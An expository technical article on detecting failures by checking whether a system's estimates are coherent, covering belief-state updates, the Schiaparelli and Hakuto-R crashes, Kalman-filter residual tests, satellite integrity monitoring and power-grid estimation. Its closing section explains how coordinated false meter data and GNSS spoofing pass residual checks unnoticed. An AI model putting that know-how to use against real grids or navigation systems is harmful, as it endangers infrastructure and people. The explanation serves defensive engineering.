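# Detecting AI and robot failures by checking whether the system's beliefs are physically and temporally coherent

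## What it means to check a system's beliefs for coherence

Coherence checking is a way to detect failures in a robot, a vehicle or an AI model while it runs. It tests whether the system's current estimates of the world fit one another, its earlier estimates, and known physical and logical limits. An altitude below ground level fails this test, as does a pedestrian who vanishes from an otherwise empty street. In both cases, an engineer can tell that some estimate is wrong without knowing the true altitude or the pedestrian's true position.

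Checking for coherence is useful because the true state is usually unknown while the system is running. In a laboratory, a person can label every pedestrian in a video and count how many the software missed, but nobody supplies labels on the road. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists redundancy, domain knowledge and consistency over time among the substitutes for labels, and all three work for conventional software as well as for neural networks.

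### Belief states

Suppose a car's perception software is tracking a pedestrian. It might estimate that one adult is 12 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right of the lane, and walking toward the road at 1.4 metres a second. That estimate, together with its uncertainty if the software keeps one, is a belief state, a term that doesn't imply the software has a mind.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, considered a robot that has to find its way around an office building with unreliable movements and unreliable sensors. The robot could store only its single most likely location, but then nothing in its memory would distinguish being sure from being lost, and a lost robot ought to stop and read a sign. They therefore defined the belief state as a probability for every possible state of the world. In symbols:

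b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

The belief in state s at time t is the probability that the world is in state s at that time, given the history h_t, which is everything the system has done and observed so far.

The system doesn't have to reprocess that whole history at every step, because a properly computed belief state already contains all the information that the old actions and observations give about where things are now. It can update the last belief state in two steps. The first, prediction, moves the probabilities forward according to how the world changes. The second, correction, then multiplies each state's probability by the chance that this state would have produced the new observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left out the prediction step, which gives wrong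 probabilities whenever the state can change between observations.

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands in a row of four squares. The third is a goal that it can recognise, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west, and it stays put if a wall blocks the way. At the start, it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares.

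| Step | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction: one move east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: no goal in view | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second move east, still no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

After two moves the robot is probably in the fourth square, a conclusion that follows from something it did not see. The same arithmetic applies to a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. An empty camera image lowers the probability that the pedestrian is in the open and raises the probability that they are behind the van, while the total probability stays at one.

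Many systems represent their beliefs crudely. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking, stores a best estimate and an ellipse of uncertainty around it. An agent built on a language model typically keeps only a text log of its actions and their results, with no explicit probabilities, as Chattopadhayay and Halder point out. To check such an agent's beliefs, one must first extract them, usually by asking it questions.

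### Four kinds of constraint

A coherence check needs a rule that the true state of the world must obey. The simplest rules are fixed bounds. For example, a pedestrian cannot be nine metres tall or walk below the road surface, and a spacecraft above the ground cannot have a negative altitude. In 2016, the computer of the Mars lander Schiaparelli calculated a negative altitude while the lander was still above the ground. Checking a bound means comparing one number with a limit, so it needs no memory or second sensor.

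Continuity and speed checks compare each belief with the one before it. At ten camera frames a second, a walking pedestrian moves about 14 centimetres between frames and a sprinter about a metre. If a pedestrian's tracked position jumps five metres between frames, the tracking is wrong, perhaps because the software has attached one person's track to another. The same checks apply to a car's estimate of its own motion. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a test that rejects an estimated movement between two laser scans if the vehicle could not physically have made it.

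Objects also do not appear or vanish without a cause, and they continue to exist when out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. If two people walk behind the van and one walks out, the belief state should still contain two people. Antonante and colleagues test for this by requiring that an obstacle not disappear from the scene unless it leaves the sensor's field of view. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes a related method by Ramanagopal and colleagues, in which a tracker links detections into short tracks and treats a track that goes missing in later frames as a probable missed detection. These rules need frequent observations. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote a check for objects that flicker in and out of a video, but did not use it on a driving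 dataset because two samples a second were too sparse.

The last kind of constraint is logical agreement between beliefs. The software cannot coherently place the same pedestrian on both the crossing and the pavement at once. Its probabilities must also agree, so the chance that the pedestrian steps into the road within two seconds cannot exceed the chance of doing so within five. Logical constraints don't depend on physics, so they also apply to systems with no body or sensors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecasting model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must put the team's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more.

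### Internal checks and evidence checks

An internal check compares the system's beliefs only with one another. The system may believe that the pedestrian is walking left while its last ten position estimates drift to the right, and a few lines of code can catch this contradiction without new sensor data. An evidence check compares a belief with a new observation or an independent source. If the system predicts that the pedestrian will be 11.9 metres away in the next frame and the sensor measures 14, the difference of 2.1 metres is the residual. Small residuals are normal because every sensor is noisy, and formal statistical tests can assess whether a residual is larger than noise alone is likely to produce.

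The distinction matters because the updating procedure can hide a poor fit between the belief state and a new observation. The correction step always rescales the probabilities to sum to one, even if the belief state had given the observation a one-in-a-million chance. The updated probabilities therefore pass an internal check. The evidence of the poor fit is the small number the procedure divided by when rescaling, which only a check that considers the observation can use.

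An evidence check is less reliable when its sources can fail together. Self-driving cars often carry both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and a monitor can compare the obstacles that each detects. Antonante and colleagues note that the comparison can still pass if both detectors miss the same obstacle, and that two classifiers trained on similar data may agree on the same wrong label. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists shared software, communication, calibration and power supplies as other reasons that apparently redundant parts of a robot can fail together. A sensor can also be unsuited to the judgement being checked. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) conclude from their survey that extra sensors are powerful for geometric tasks, such as locating an object, but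 that simple sensor signals can't adequately monitor a purely semantic judgement, such as what the object is.

### Why a confidence score is not enough

Neural networks usually attach a confidence score to each output, but they can be wrong with high confidence, so the obvious monitor, which raises an alarm when the score is low, can miss failures. A classifier's scores typically come from a function called softmax, which rescales the network's raw outputs so that they sum to one. Ferreira and colleagues stress that softmax is only a normalisation and often yields overconfident predictions.

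A confidence score also covers only one output at a time. A detector might find the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.98 in one frame, find nothing in the next, and find the pedestrian again at 0.97 in the frame after that. Neither score looks suspicious, but the outputs contradict each other from frame to frame. Kang and colleagues tested consistency checks on video of a street at night, using a vehicle detector trained on still images. For each check, they took the ten errors with the highest confidence, and some were at the 94th percentile of confidence among all the detector's outputs. A monitor that looked only for low-confidence detections would have missed these errors.

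Better confidence scores would help, but they would measure calibration rather than coherence. A system is calibrated if the things to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and checking this requires a record of what happened. Checking coherence requires only the system's own estimates and the rules that connect them, so it can be done immediately.

### What a failed check proves, and what a passed check does not

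Suppose the camera software places the pedestrian at 12 metres and the lidar software places the same pedestrian at 20 metres. Since there is only one true distance, their errors must add up to at least 8 metres, so at least one estimate is off by 4 metres or more. If both estimates are 12 metres, both may be correct. But if the pedestrian is really at 22 metres, both are off by 10 metres, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

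An incoherent set of beliefs must contain an error, provided the constraint it violates really holds, but a coherent set can also be wrong. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the extreme example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that every stock price will rise by precisely 150%. A coherent error is a wrong belief that satisfies every constraint being checked. Software makes one when it mistakes a life-size cardboard figure for a pedestrian, if the figure has a plausible height, never jumps or vanishes, and camera and lidar data place it in the same spot.

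Coherence can still be informative on average. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven language models for a probability directly and then, in separate calls, for the components needed to calculate it. Every question had a known correct answer. In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct and calculated probabilities went with larger errors, and direct answers with a wide gap were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a narrow gap. Answers with a narrow gap were still off by an amount equivalent to roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Passing the check therefore made an answer more likely to be good but came nowhere near guaranteeing it.

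A failed check shows that something is wrong but generally not what. Fluri and colleagues make this point about pairs of forecasts, and Antonante and colleagues make it about pairs of detectors, where the test itself may also be at fault. Further comparisons can narrow down the cause. If radar and lidar agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera is most likely at fault. Kang and colleagues inspected 50 cases flagged by a check for objects that appear too briefly. The detector had made a mistake in 44 of them. In the other six, the detector was right and the error was in the code that matched objects from frame to frame.

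The constraint must also hold, or violating it does not show an error. Fluri and colleagues mostly restrict themselves to rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will find fewer errors that way. Few rules about physical systems are free of exceptions. For example, the rule that pedestrians do not vanish fails when one of them gets into a parked car.

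### Alarms, delays and rare failures

Most checks produce a score, such as the number of metres by which a track jumped. An engineer has to choose a threshold, the score above which the check raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which occur while the system is working correctly, but increases missed failures, during which no alarm sounds. The detection delay, the time from the start of a failure to the alarm, also matters. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres every second, so a correct alarm that comes a second late may be useless.

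A false-alarm rate that seems low can still make a monitor useless. For example, a check that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of those runs, it produces 36 false alarms an hour. If real failures occur once in 100 hours and the check catches 95% of them with one alarm each, then over 100 hours the operator gets 3,600 false alarms and an average of 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 3,800 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3.8 million runs.

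In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits its performance. According to lecture notes from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, people disable or ignore a system that raises frequent false alarms.

One common remedy is to require persistence, for example by sounding the alarm only after three failed checks in a row. But false alarms are rarely independent. For example, glare that confuses the camera in one frame is likely to be there in the next. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001 cubed, or one in a billion, which would nearly eliminate the problem. If each false alarm instead has an even chance of continuing into the next check, the rule still leaves nine false alarms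 an hour, and about one alarm in 950 is real.

Waiting for the third check delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels just under 3 metres. A failure that lasts for only two checks never triggers the alarm. The tolerable wait depends on the process, and is much shorter for a car approaching a pedestrian than for software that classifies heart rhythms. Kang and colleagues build a time scale into the constraint itself, so that a change counts as suspect if a state appears or disappears for less than a set time. They suggest one second for television footage. For heart rhythms they use 30 seconds, because European cardiology guidelines require at least that much signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

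## Two landers that misjudged their altitude

The Mars lander Schiaparelli crashed on 19 October 2016, more than 40 seconds after its software detected that two of its estimates disagreed. The software had no useful response. The Moon lander Hakuto-R crashed in April 2023 after its software detected a similar disagreement and responded by ignoring a correctly working laser rangefinder for the rest of the descent.

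### Schiaparelli's second of bad data

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent Schiaparelli to Mars to practise landing before a larger mission, but the lander crashed. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports an inquiry board's findings on the crash.

The lander had two main instruments for working out its position during the descent. An inertial measurement unit measured the lander's rotation rate and acceleration, and a radar on its underside measured the distance to the ground. The computer worked out the lander's attitude (which way it was pointing) by integrating the rotation rate, which means multiplying each measured rate by the time it lasted and adding up the results. An error in the rate therefore stays in the attitude estimate until something corrects it.

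The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing violently. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the descent from the radio data. It reports that the rotation sensor saturated at its limit of about 187.5 degrees a second for about one second. During that time the inertial unit set a warning flag, and the software used the maximum rate as though it were a measurement. The lander was swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second, so its rotations largely cancelled out, but the software added up a second of fast rotation in one direction. Its estimate of the lander's attitude ended up about 165 degrees wrong, or almost upside down.

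The engineers had believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, during which a rate of 187.5 degrees a second adds less than 3 degrees. Nobody recorded the real duration when the project accepted the unit, and nobody tested the unit in saturation after delivery. The board thought that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag. Tolker-Nielsen adds that the project would then probably never have found the other weaknesses in the design, including how the software handled a failed check.

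The swinging soon died down, and the lander hung normally from its parachute, but its estimated attitude remained nearly upside down. The error had no visible effect for almost a minute, until the radar came on.

A radar measures range along its beam, and the beam points straight down only if the lander is upright. To get the altitude, the software multiplied the range by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical:

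altitude = range × cos(angle)

For a lander tilted by 5 degrees, a range of 4,000 metres gives an altitude of 3,985 metres. At 165 degrees the cosine is −0.966, so the same range gives about −3,860 metres. The formula is working properly, because a beam that points upward can hit the ground only if the ground is overhead. In one of the real measurements that Aboudan and colleagues analysed, the central beam gave a range of 4,764 metres. At 165 degrees, that range gives an altitude of about −4,600 metres, but the lander was really about 4,756 metres above the surface.

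### An alarm that could not change the outcome

Tolker-Nielsen gives the following times for the descent, in Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Parachute fires; the rotation sensor saturates shortly afterwards |
| 14:46:03 | Front heat shield drops away |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | Software starts using the radar despite the failed check |
| 14:46:49 | Parachute and back shell separate |
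| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, at about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | Impact at about 150 metres a second |
| 14:48:05 | Planned landing time |

Before using the radar for control, the software compared the radar's velocity and altitude readings with those from the inertial unit. This check failed for more than five seconds. Short accounts of the accident tend to omit this failure. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), for example, goes straight from the wrong attitude to the calculated position below ground.

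The lander could not land without its radar, so the designers programmed it to wait a few seconds if the check kept failing and then use the radar anyway. The alarm could therefore delay the use of the radar but could not prevent it or correct anything.

The designers had considered only a faulty radar as an explanation for a failed check. However, the software used the inertial attitude to calculate what they labelled the radar altitude, so an attitude error would also make the radar look wrong. Tolker-Nielsen notes that the software correctly detected the inconsistency and then, as programmed, combined an accurate range with a wrong attitude.

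What followed was automatic. The software was to release the parachute once the altitude fell below a limit, and a large negative altitude is below any limit. The thrusters then started, but the rule for stopping them depended on the lander's total energy, which for each kilogram is

energy = gravity × altitude + speed² / 2

At 80 metres per second, roughly the lander's speed under its parachute, the speed term is 3,200 joules per kilogram. When the lander was 3.7 km up, its calculated altitude would have been about −3,570 metres. With Martian gravity of about 3.7 metres per second squared, that makes the altitude term about −13,200 joules per kilogram. The total was far below the threshold for switching off, so the thrusters stopped after three seconds, as soon as the software allowed. According to ESA, they should have fired for 30 seconds.

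No check tested whether the estimated altitude or attitude was plausible. The radar was continuously receiving echoes from the ground, which was evidence against the attitude estimate, because an upside-down lander's radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echoes.

The board recommended checks on both quantities. One confirms that the altitude is not negative. Others compare the altitude with its value a second earlier, or with the timeline prepared before the flight, which put the landing 79 seconds after the software began using the radar. The board also suggested checking that the lander's downward acceleration never exceeds gravity, which is a good way to catch an attitude error. When a lander falls at a steady speed, its parachute pulls it upward with a force equal to the lander's weight. If the software's attitude estimate is nearly upside down, it will treat that pull as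 a push toward the ground, add gravity, and calculate a downward acceleration of almost twice gravity. In principle, the check could have found the error before the radar was on.

### Would a limit on altitude have been enough?

If the software had rejected negative altitudes, it would not have released the parachute at 14:46:49, when the lander was about 4 km up. ESA's *Schiaparelli with thrusters on* (2016) gives the planned release height as about 1.2 km, at a speed of around 240 km/h. At the speeds involved, the lander would have stayed under its parachute for roughly 40 seconds longer.

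But even if the software had rejected the wrong altitude, it would still have needed a correct one to determine when to release the parachute and start the thrusters. The inertial unit could not provide it, since Aboudan and colleagues found that the computer's attitude, velocity and position were all wrong after the parachute opened. If the software had waited indefinitely, the lander would have hit the ground still on its parachute, at not far below 240 km/h. The lander had a crushable underside to absorb the landing, but ESA's *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli descent sequence* gives the intended touchdown speed as only a few metres per second.

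A cruder altitude estimate would have helped. The lander was hanging from a parachute, so it was roughly upright, and the software could have treated the radar range as the altitude. The measurements in Aboudan and colleagues' reconstruction suggest that this would have been fairly accurate, and probably good enough for deciding when to release the parachute. At one point the lander was tilted by about 20 degrees, probably by wind, and the central beam's range was 7% more than the altitude. Ten seconds later the tilt was about 5 degrees and the difference was 0.2%.

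It would not have been enough for the final descent on thrusters. The radar measured velocity along the lander's own axes, so the software still needed the lander's attitude to tell vertical motion from sideways motion. But the radar had four beams pointing in different directions, and if the ground is flat, the four ranges determine the lander's tilt without the inertial unit. After the crash, Aboudan and colleagues calculated both the tilt and the altitude by fitting a plane to the ranges.

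The board believed that something similar could have worked during the flight. It thought the radar could have determined two of the three attitude angles, and that with suitable control modes a soft landing might still have been possible. So a bound on altitude would have prevented the premature parachute release, but the lander would probably still have crashed without a second way to estimate attitude and altitude.

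The board therefore asked for back-up landing modes as well as checks. It also asked the engineers to work out what would happen in degraded conditions each time the spacecraft changed configuration. For the follow-up mission, which was to carry two inertial units, it suggested ignoring their readings while the parachutes opened. Tolker-Nielsen attributes some of the original gaps to a shortage of funds, which led the project to give up redundant electronics, and to pressure to meet the launch date, which then encouraged shortcuts in fault handling. But the board did not accept the lack of spare hardware as an excuse, because the existing instruments provided partly overlapping data.

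### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

Hakuto-R, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, began its descent to the Moon from about 100 km up on 26 April 2023, Japan time. It estimated its altitude with an inertial unit and a laser rangefinder, and SpaceNews reports that the two converged early in the descent. When the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km, and the rangefinder's reading rose by the same amount.

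According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software compared this reading with its own estimate and found a larger gap than its design allowed for. It treated the rangefinder as faulty and blocked its altitude data from then on. The company's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that it had added this filter "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure."

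The filter wrongly assumed that the rangefinder's readings could not jump. A lander cannot move 3 km upward in an instant, so its height above a fixed reference level must change continuously. But a rangefinder measures height above the ground directly below, and that height can change by kilometres when the lander crosses a cliff. The reading appeared anomalous only because the software did not account for the cliff.

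The lander then slowed to less than 1 metre a second, upright, as it should have at the surface. Its estimated altitude reached zero when its real altitude was about 5 km. The crater rim explains about 3 km of the error, and the rest probably built up because an inertial estimate drifts when nothing corrects it. Descending that slowly, the lander would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground, and it ran out of propellant first. It then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres a second.

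By then there was another contradiction. A lander that is still descending at zero altitude should touch the surface almost immediately. The lack of contact by the scheduled landing time was therefore good evidence that the altitude estimate was wrong, and the blocked rangefinder was still providing the correct value.

The crater was not part of the original plan, which was to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. Ujiie said the company wanted the mission to bring more benefit to itself and its payload customers. Mehta writes in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch. The company had simulated the landing many times, but it said the simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route.

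A filter like this can pass every test over a plain because the constraint it enforces is true there. Changing the landing site made the constraint false, even though the filter's code stayed the same. Draper, an American engineering company, supplied the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame on behalf of ispace and linked the failure to the requirements ispace had set for it.

### Deciding which estimate to distrust

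Both alarms correctly indicated that something was wrong. Schiaparelli's attitude estimate was off by 165 degrees, and after Hakuto-R passed the crater rim, its estimate of its height above the ground was about 3 km too low. But neither alarm showed which estimate was at fault. Both design teams had assumed before launch that it would be the ranging sensor's, but on both flights the ranging sensor was right.

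Swapping the two landers' rules would not have fixed the basic problem in either design, although Hakuto-R might well have landed, because it would have started using its rangefinder again after a few seconds. Schiaparelli would have discarded its radar and been left with a corrupted inertial estimate.

Even the checks that the Schiaparelli board recommended would not suit every landing. One of them would reject an altitude that changes from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. That rule would have worked for Schiaparelli because the terrain around its impact point was very flat, according to Aboudan and colleagues. Hakuto-R's filter was a similar check, but at the rim of Atlas Crater, such a limit on jumps would reject correct readings unless the software also accounted for the terrain.

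In both descents, other evidence could have identified the wrong estimate. For Schiaparelli, the radar echoes and the acceleration both conflicted with the estimated attitude. For Hakuto-R, a terrain map could have been used to predict that the measured altitude would jump by about 3 km at the rim. Later readings could also have helped. If a rangefinder reads 3 km higher than expected but its readings then change at the rate the lander is descending, it is more likely to be measuring lower ground than to be broken. Tracking systems often use statistical rules to reject measurements, but a rule that compares each reading with the same wrong estimate can keep rejecting correct readings indefinitely.

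The right response also depends on what the system can do without the suspect sensor. A car with doubtful perception can often slow down and stop, but a lander under a parachute cannot wait for better information, and switching off a sensor it needs to land does not make it safer. ESA had faced a related problem in 1996, when it lost the first Ariane 5 rocket after a software error caused the rocket's inertial units to stop sending usable flight data. The third recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was not to allow any sensor to stop sending best-effort data.

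The fear of a broken rangefinder was still reasonable. ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on the Moon on 6 June 2025. ispace (2025) traced the failure to the rangefinder hardware, which delivered valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down enough. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software fixes made after the first crash had worked. Filtering out bad readings would not have helped, because the lander did not get valid ones in time. The second crash also suggests that permanently blocking the rangefinder on Hakuto-R had little benefit, because even if the sensor had been faulty, the lander would still have needed another way to measure its altitude.

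## Residual tests in tracking, satellite navigation and power grids

A 7-metre gap between a predicted and a measured distance may be ordinary noise or a sign of failure, depending on how accurate the prediction and the sensor are. Tracking software, satellite receivers and power-grid control centres use much the same statistical test to tell the difference, and engineers can choose its false-alarm rate in advance. But the test relies on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, and it can miss several errors that are consistent with one another.

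### The chi-square test

A Kalman filter calculates the residual by subtracting the reading it predicted from the actual one:

ν = z − Hx̂

Here z is the reading, x̂ is the predicted state, and H is a matrix that converts a state into the reading it should produce. If a radar measures only distance, H extracts the distance from a state that also includes speed.

The filter also calculates how much the residual should vary:

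S = HPHᵀ + R

P is the uncertainty of the predicted state, so the first term is the part of the variation that comes from the prediction. R is the part that comes from sensor noise. When a sensor measures several quantities at once, S is a matrix that also records which errors tend to occur together. The test statistic is the squared residual relative to its expected size:

d = νᵀS⁻¹ν

If the filter's model is right, d follows a chi-square distribution, whose average equals the number of quantities measured. According to *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025), the model is right when the equations for motion and measurement are correct, the noise is Gaussian and independent from one moment to the next, and the filter's values for the uncertainties match the real ones.

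Suppose a filter predicts that an object is 100 metres away, with S = 4 m², and the sensor measures 107 metres. The residual is 7 metres, so d = 7² / 4 = 12.25. For a single quantity, noise alone pushes d above 6.63 1% of the time, so a test with that threshold rejects the reading. Noise would produce a residual this large about once in 2,150 readings. If S were 16 m², d would be 3.06, and the test would accept the same reading.

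At ten checks a second, a 1% false-alarm rate is far too high for an alarm that stops a vehicle. Trackers mostly use the test for a less drastic step called gating, in which they skip any reading that fails and continue with the prediction.

### Overconfident filters

Gating works only if S is about right. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) defines a filter as overconfident if its stated uncertainty is too small for its real errors, and underconfident if that uncertainty is too large. An underconfident filter accepts readings it should reject. Overconfidence is more dangerous because the filter rejects readings that could correct its estimate.

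If the residuals have a true variance of 4 m² but the filter calculates S = 1 m², it rejects any reading more than 2.6 metres from its prediction. The residuals have a standard deviation of 2 metres, so the filter rejects about 20% of good readings instead of 1%.

Losing a fifth of the readings might be tolerable if the predictions stayed accurate. But suppose the object starts moving away 6 metres a second faster, and the filter allows for almost no change in speed. The sensor takes one reading a second. S starts at 4 m² and grows by 1 m² with each rejected reading.

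| Seconds after the change | Residual (m) | S (m²) | d | Result at a threshold of 6.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 9.0 | Rejected |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 28.8 | Rejected |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 54.0 | Rejected |

Every reading is correct, but each one fits the filter's prediction worse than the last. A filter that allowed for such changes might have started with S = 16 m². The first reading would then have given d = 2.25, and the filter would have used it to correct its estimate. In many filters, S eventually grows enough for a reading to pass again, but Hakuto-R's software permanently blocked its rangefinder after one failed comparison.

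Engineers can look for overconfidence by averaging d over many readings. For one measured quantity, the average should be about 1, and a much higher value means that S is too small. The average must include the rejected readings, because gating removes the largest residuals. In the example where the true variance is 4 m² and the filter calculates 1 m², d averages 4 over all readings but only about 1.8 over the accepted ones.

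The same selection can make a well-tuned filter overconfident. When a sensor measures two quantities and the gate accepts 95% of good readings, the average of d over accepted readings is 1.685, not 2. Software that adjusts its own noise settings would reduce R, because the low average looks like a sign of overestimated noise. That makes S smaller, so the gate rejects more good readings.

Or's simulation of this used a tracker whose model of the world was exactly right. The self-adjusting filter ended up with a noise setting about 20% too low and accepted 91.0% of readings, compared with 93.6% for a filter with fixed, correct settings. Dividing d by a known correction factor, which depends only on the gate and the number of quantities measured, brought the noise setting to within about 4% of the true value.

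Even the correctly tuned gate raised the average position error, from 3.3 without a gate to 5.4 with one, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. The simulation contained no faulty readings, so the gate could only do harm. In a real tracker, it would also have the benefit of rejecting some faulty readings. A residual test also can't confirm that the estimated state is accurate. Engineers check this in simulations where they know the true state, and *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes tuning filters by comparing their actual errors with the uncertainty they calculate.

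### Detecting a fault and identifying it

A failed test doesn't show which measurement is wrong. Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, illustrate the geometry with one unknown quantity measured three times. With only two measurements, say 100 and 107 metres, the test can only examine their difference, and a fault in either sensor could produce the same difference. If a third measurement is 100.5 metres, the 107 is probably wrong, provided that only one sensor has failed.

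A satellite navigation receiver has to work out four unknowns, which are its position in three dimensions and the error of its own clock. Each satellite contributes one measured distance. Aircraft receivers check whether these distances agree, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011) gives the number of satellites that each step requires.

| Satellites in view | What the receiver can do |
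|---|---|
| 4 | Calculate a position, but not check it |
| 5 | Detect a fault and issue a warning |
| 6 or more | Detect a fault and exclude the faulty satellite |

With four satellites, some position and clock error will fit all the distances exactly, even if one distance is wrong. A fifth satellite gives the receiver one more distance than it needs, so a large enough fault leaves a residual. The residual doesn't identify the faulty satellite, because leaving out any one of the five lets the other four fit exactly. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each in turn and test the other five. Only the group without the faulty satellite should agree. The satellites must also be well spread across the sky, since a poor arrangement makes some faults hard to detect.

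Excluding a satellite reduces interruptions but increases the chance that the crew relies on a dangerously wrong position. Joerger and Pervan consider an aircraft on its landing approach. If the receiver can only issue a warning, the crew has to break off the approach. If it can exclude a satellite, the approach can continue, but the receiver may have excluded a good satellite and kept the faulty one.

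According to Navipedia, the specification for civil GPS allows about one failure in 10,000 hours, while some aviation uses can tolerate only one dangerous undetected failure in 10 million hours. The monitor can therefore miss no more than about one failure in a thousand. Most RAIM methods for aviation assume that two satellites won't fail at once. That assumption becomes weaker as receivers use more satellites. Joerger and Pervan expected a receiver in Chicago to have 25 to 35 in view once four national and regional systems were complete.

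### Conservation in a power grid

A control centre can't measure everything about a power grid directly, so it estimates the grid's state from thousands of meter readings. It uses the estimate to decide, for example, how much each generator should produce. The readings constrain one another because electrical power does not accumulate at a junction. If 100 units flow in and two lines carry 60 and 40 out, the readings are consistent.

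Now suppose the incoming meter reads 110 while the others still read 60 and 40. The estimator finds the flows that best fit all three readings by least squares, which means minimising the sum of the squared residuals. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 106.7 in, with 63.3 and 43.3 out. Each reading then differs from the fit by 3.3 units. If a typical meter error is 1 unit, the statistic is 3 × 3.33² = 33.3, far above the 1% threshold of 6.63.

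The test has detected the fault but cannot identify which reading is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size. Three readings and two unknown flows leave only one spare reading, as with five satellites. Real grids have many more spare readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) used a standard test grid in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* with 300 nodes, 299 unknown voltage angles and 1,122 meter readings, which leaves 823 spare.

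With so many spare readings, a control centre can usually find the faulty meter too. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) describes a chi-square test that first checks whether any reading is bad. A second test then looks for the faulty reading, often by picking the one with the largest residual relative to its expected size. The software can remove that reading, estimate the state again and repeat until the test passes. Liu and colleagues note that this works well for unrelated faults but less well for related ones, because several bad readings can pull the estimate toward themselves and make a good meter look the worst.

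Residual tests can also miss bad readings that agree with each other. If the three meters all read 10% too high, at 110, 66 and 44, power in still equals power out, so all the residuals are zero and the test passes.

### Why some false data cannot be detected

Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. They used a simplified linear model of the grid,

z = Hx + e

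where z is the list of readings, x is the true state, e is the meter noise, and H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The least-squares estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters.

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimated state by an amount c. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, which is the change that the meters would show if the state really had shifted by c. The proof takes two lines:

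New estimate: (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

New residual: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is identical to the old one, noise included, so a lower threshold, more accurate meters or any other test that uses only the residual would not help. In the junction example, x is the pair of outgoing flows and c is (6, 4), so Hc adds 10, 6 and 4 to the readings.

Satellite receivers have the same weakness. Psiaki and Humphreys's *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* describes a transmitter that broadcasts a false signal for every satellite in view. It first matches the true signals at low power, then raises its power until the receiver locks on to the false ones, and finally shifts them together so that the receiver computes a false position. The measured distances remain consistent with one another, so the residuals stay small. In controlled tests, researchers have used false GPS signals to send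 a hovering drone into a dive and to steer a yacht off course.

### What an attacker needs

To attack a grid this way, someone has to know H and change every reading for which Hc is not zero. Both are difficult, because power companies usually keep the details of their grids secret, and changing the readings requires tampering with the meters or intercepting the readings on the way to the control centre.

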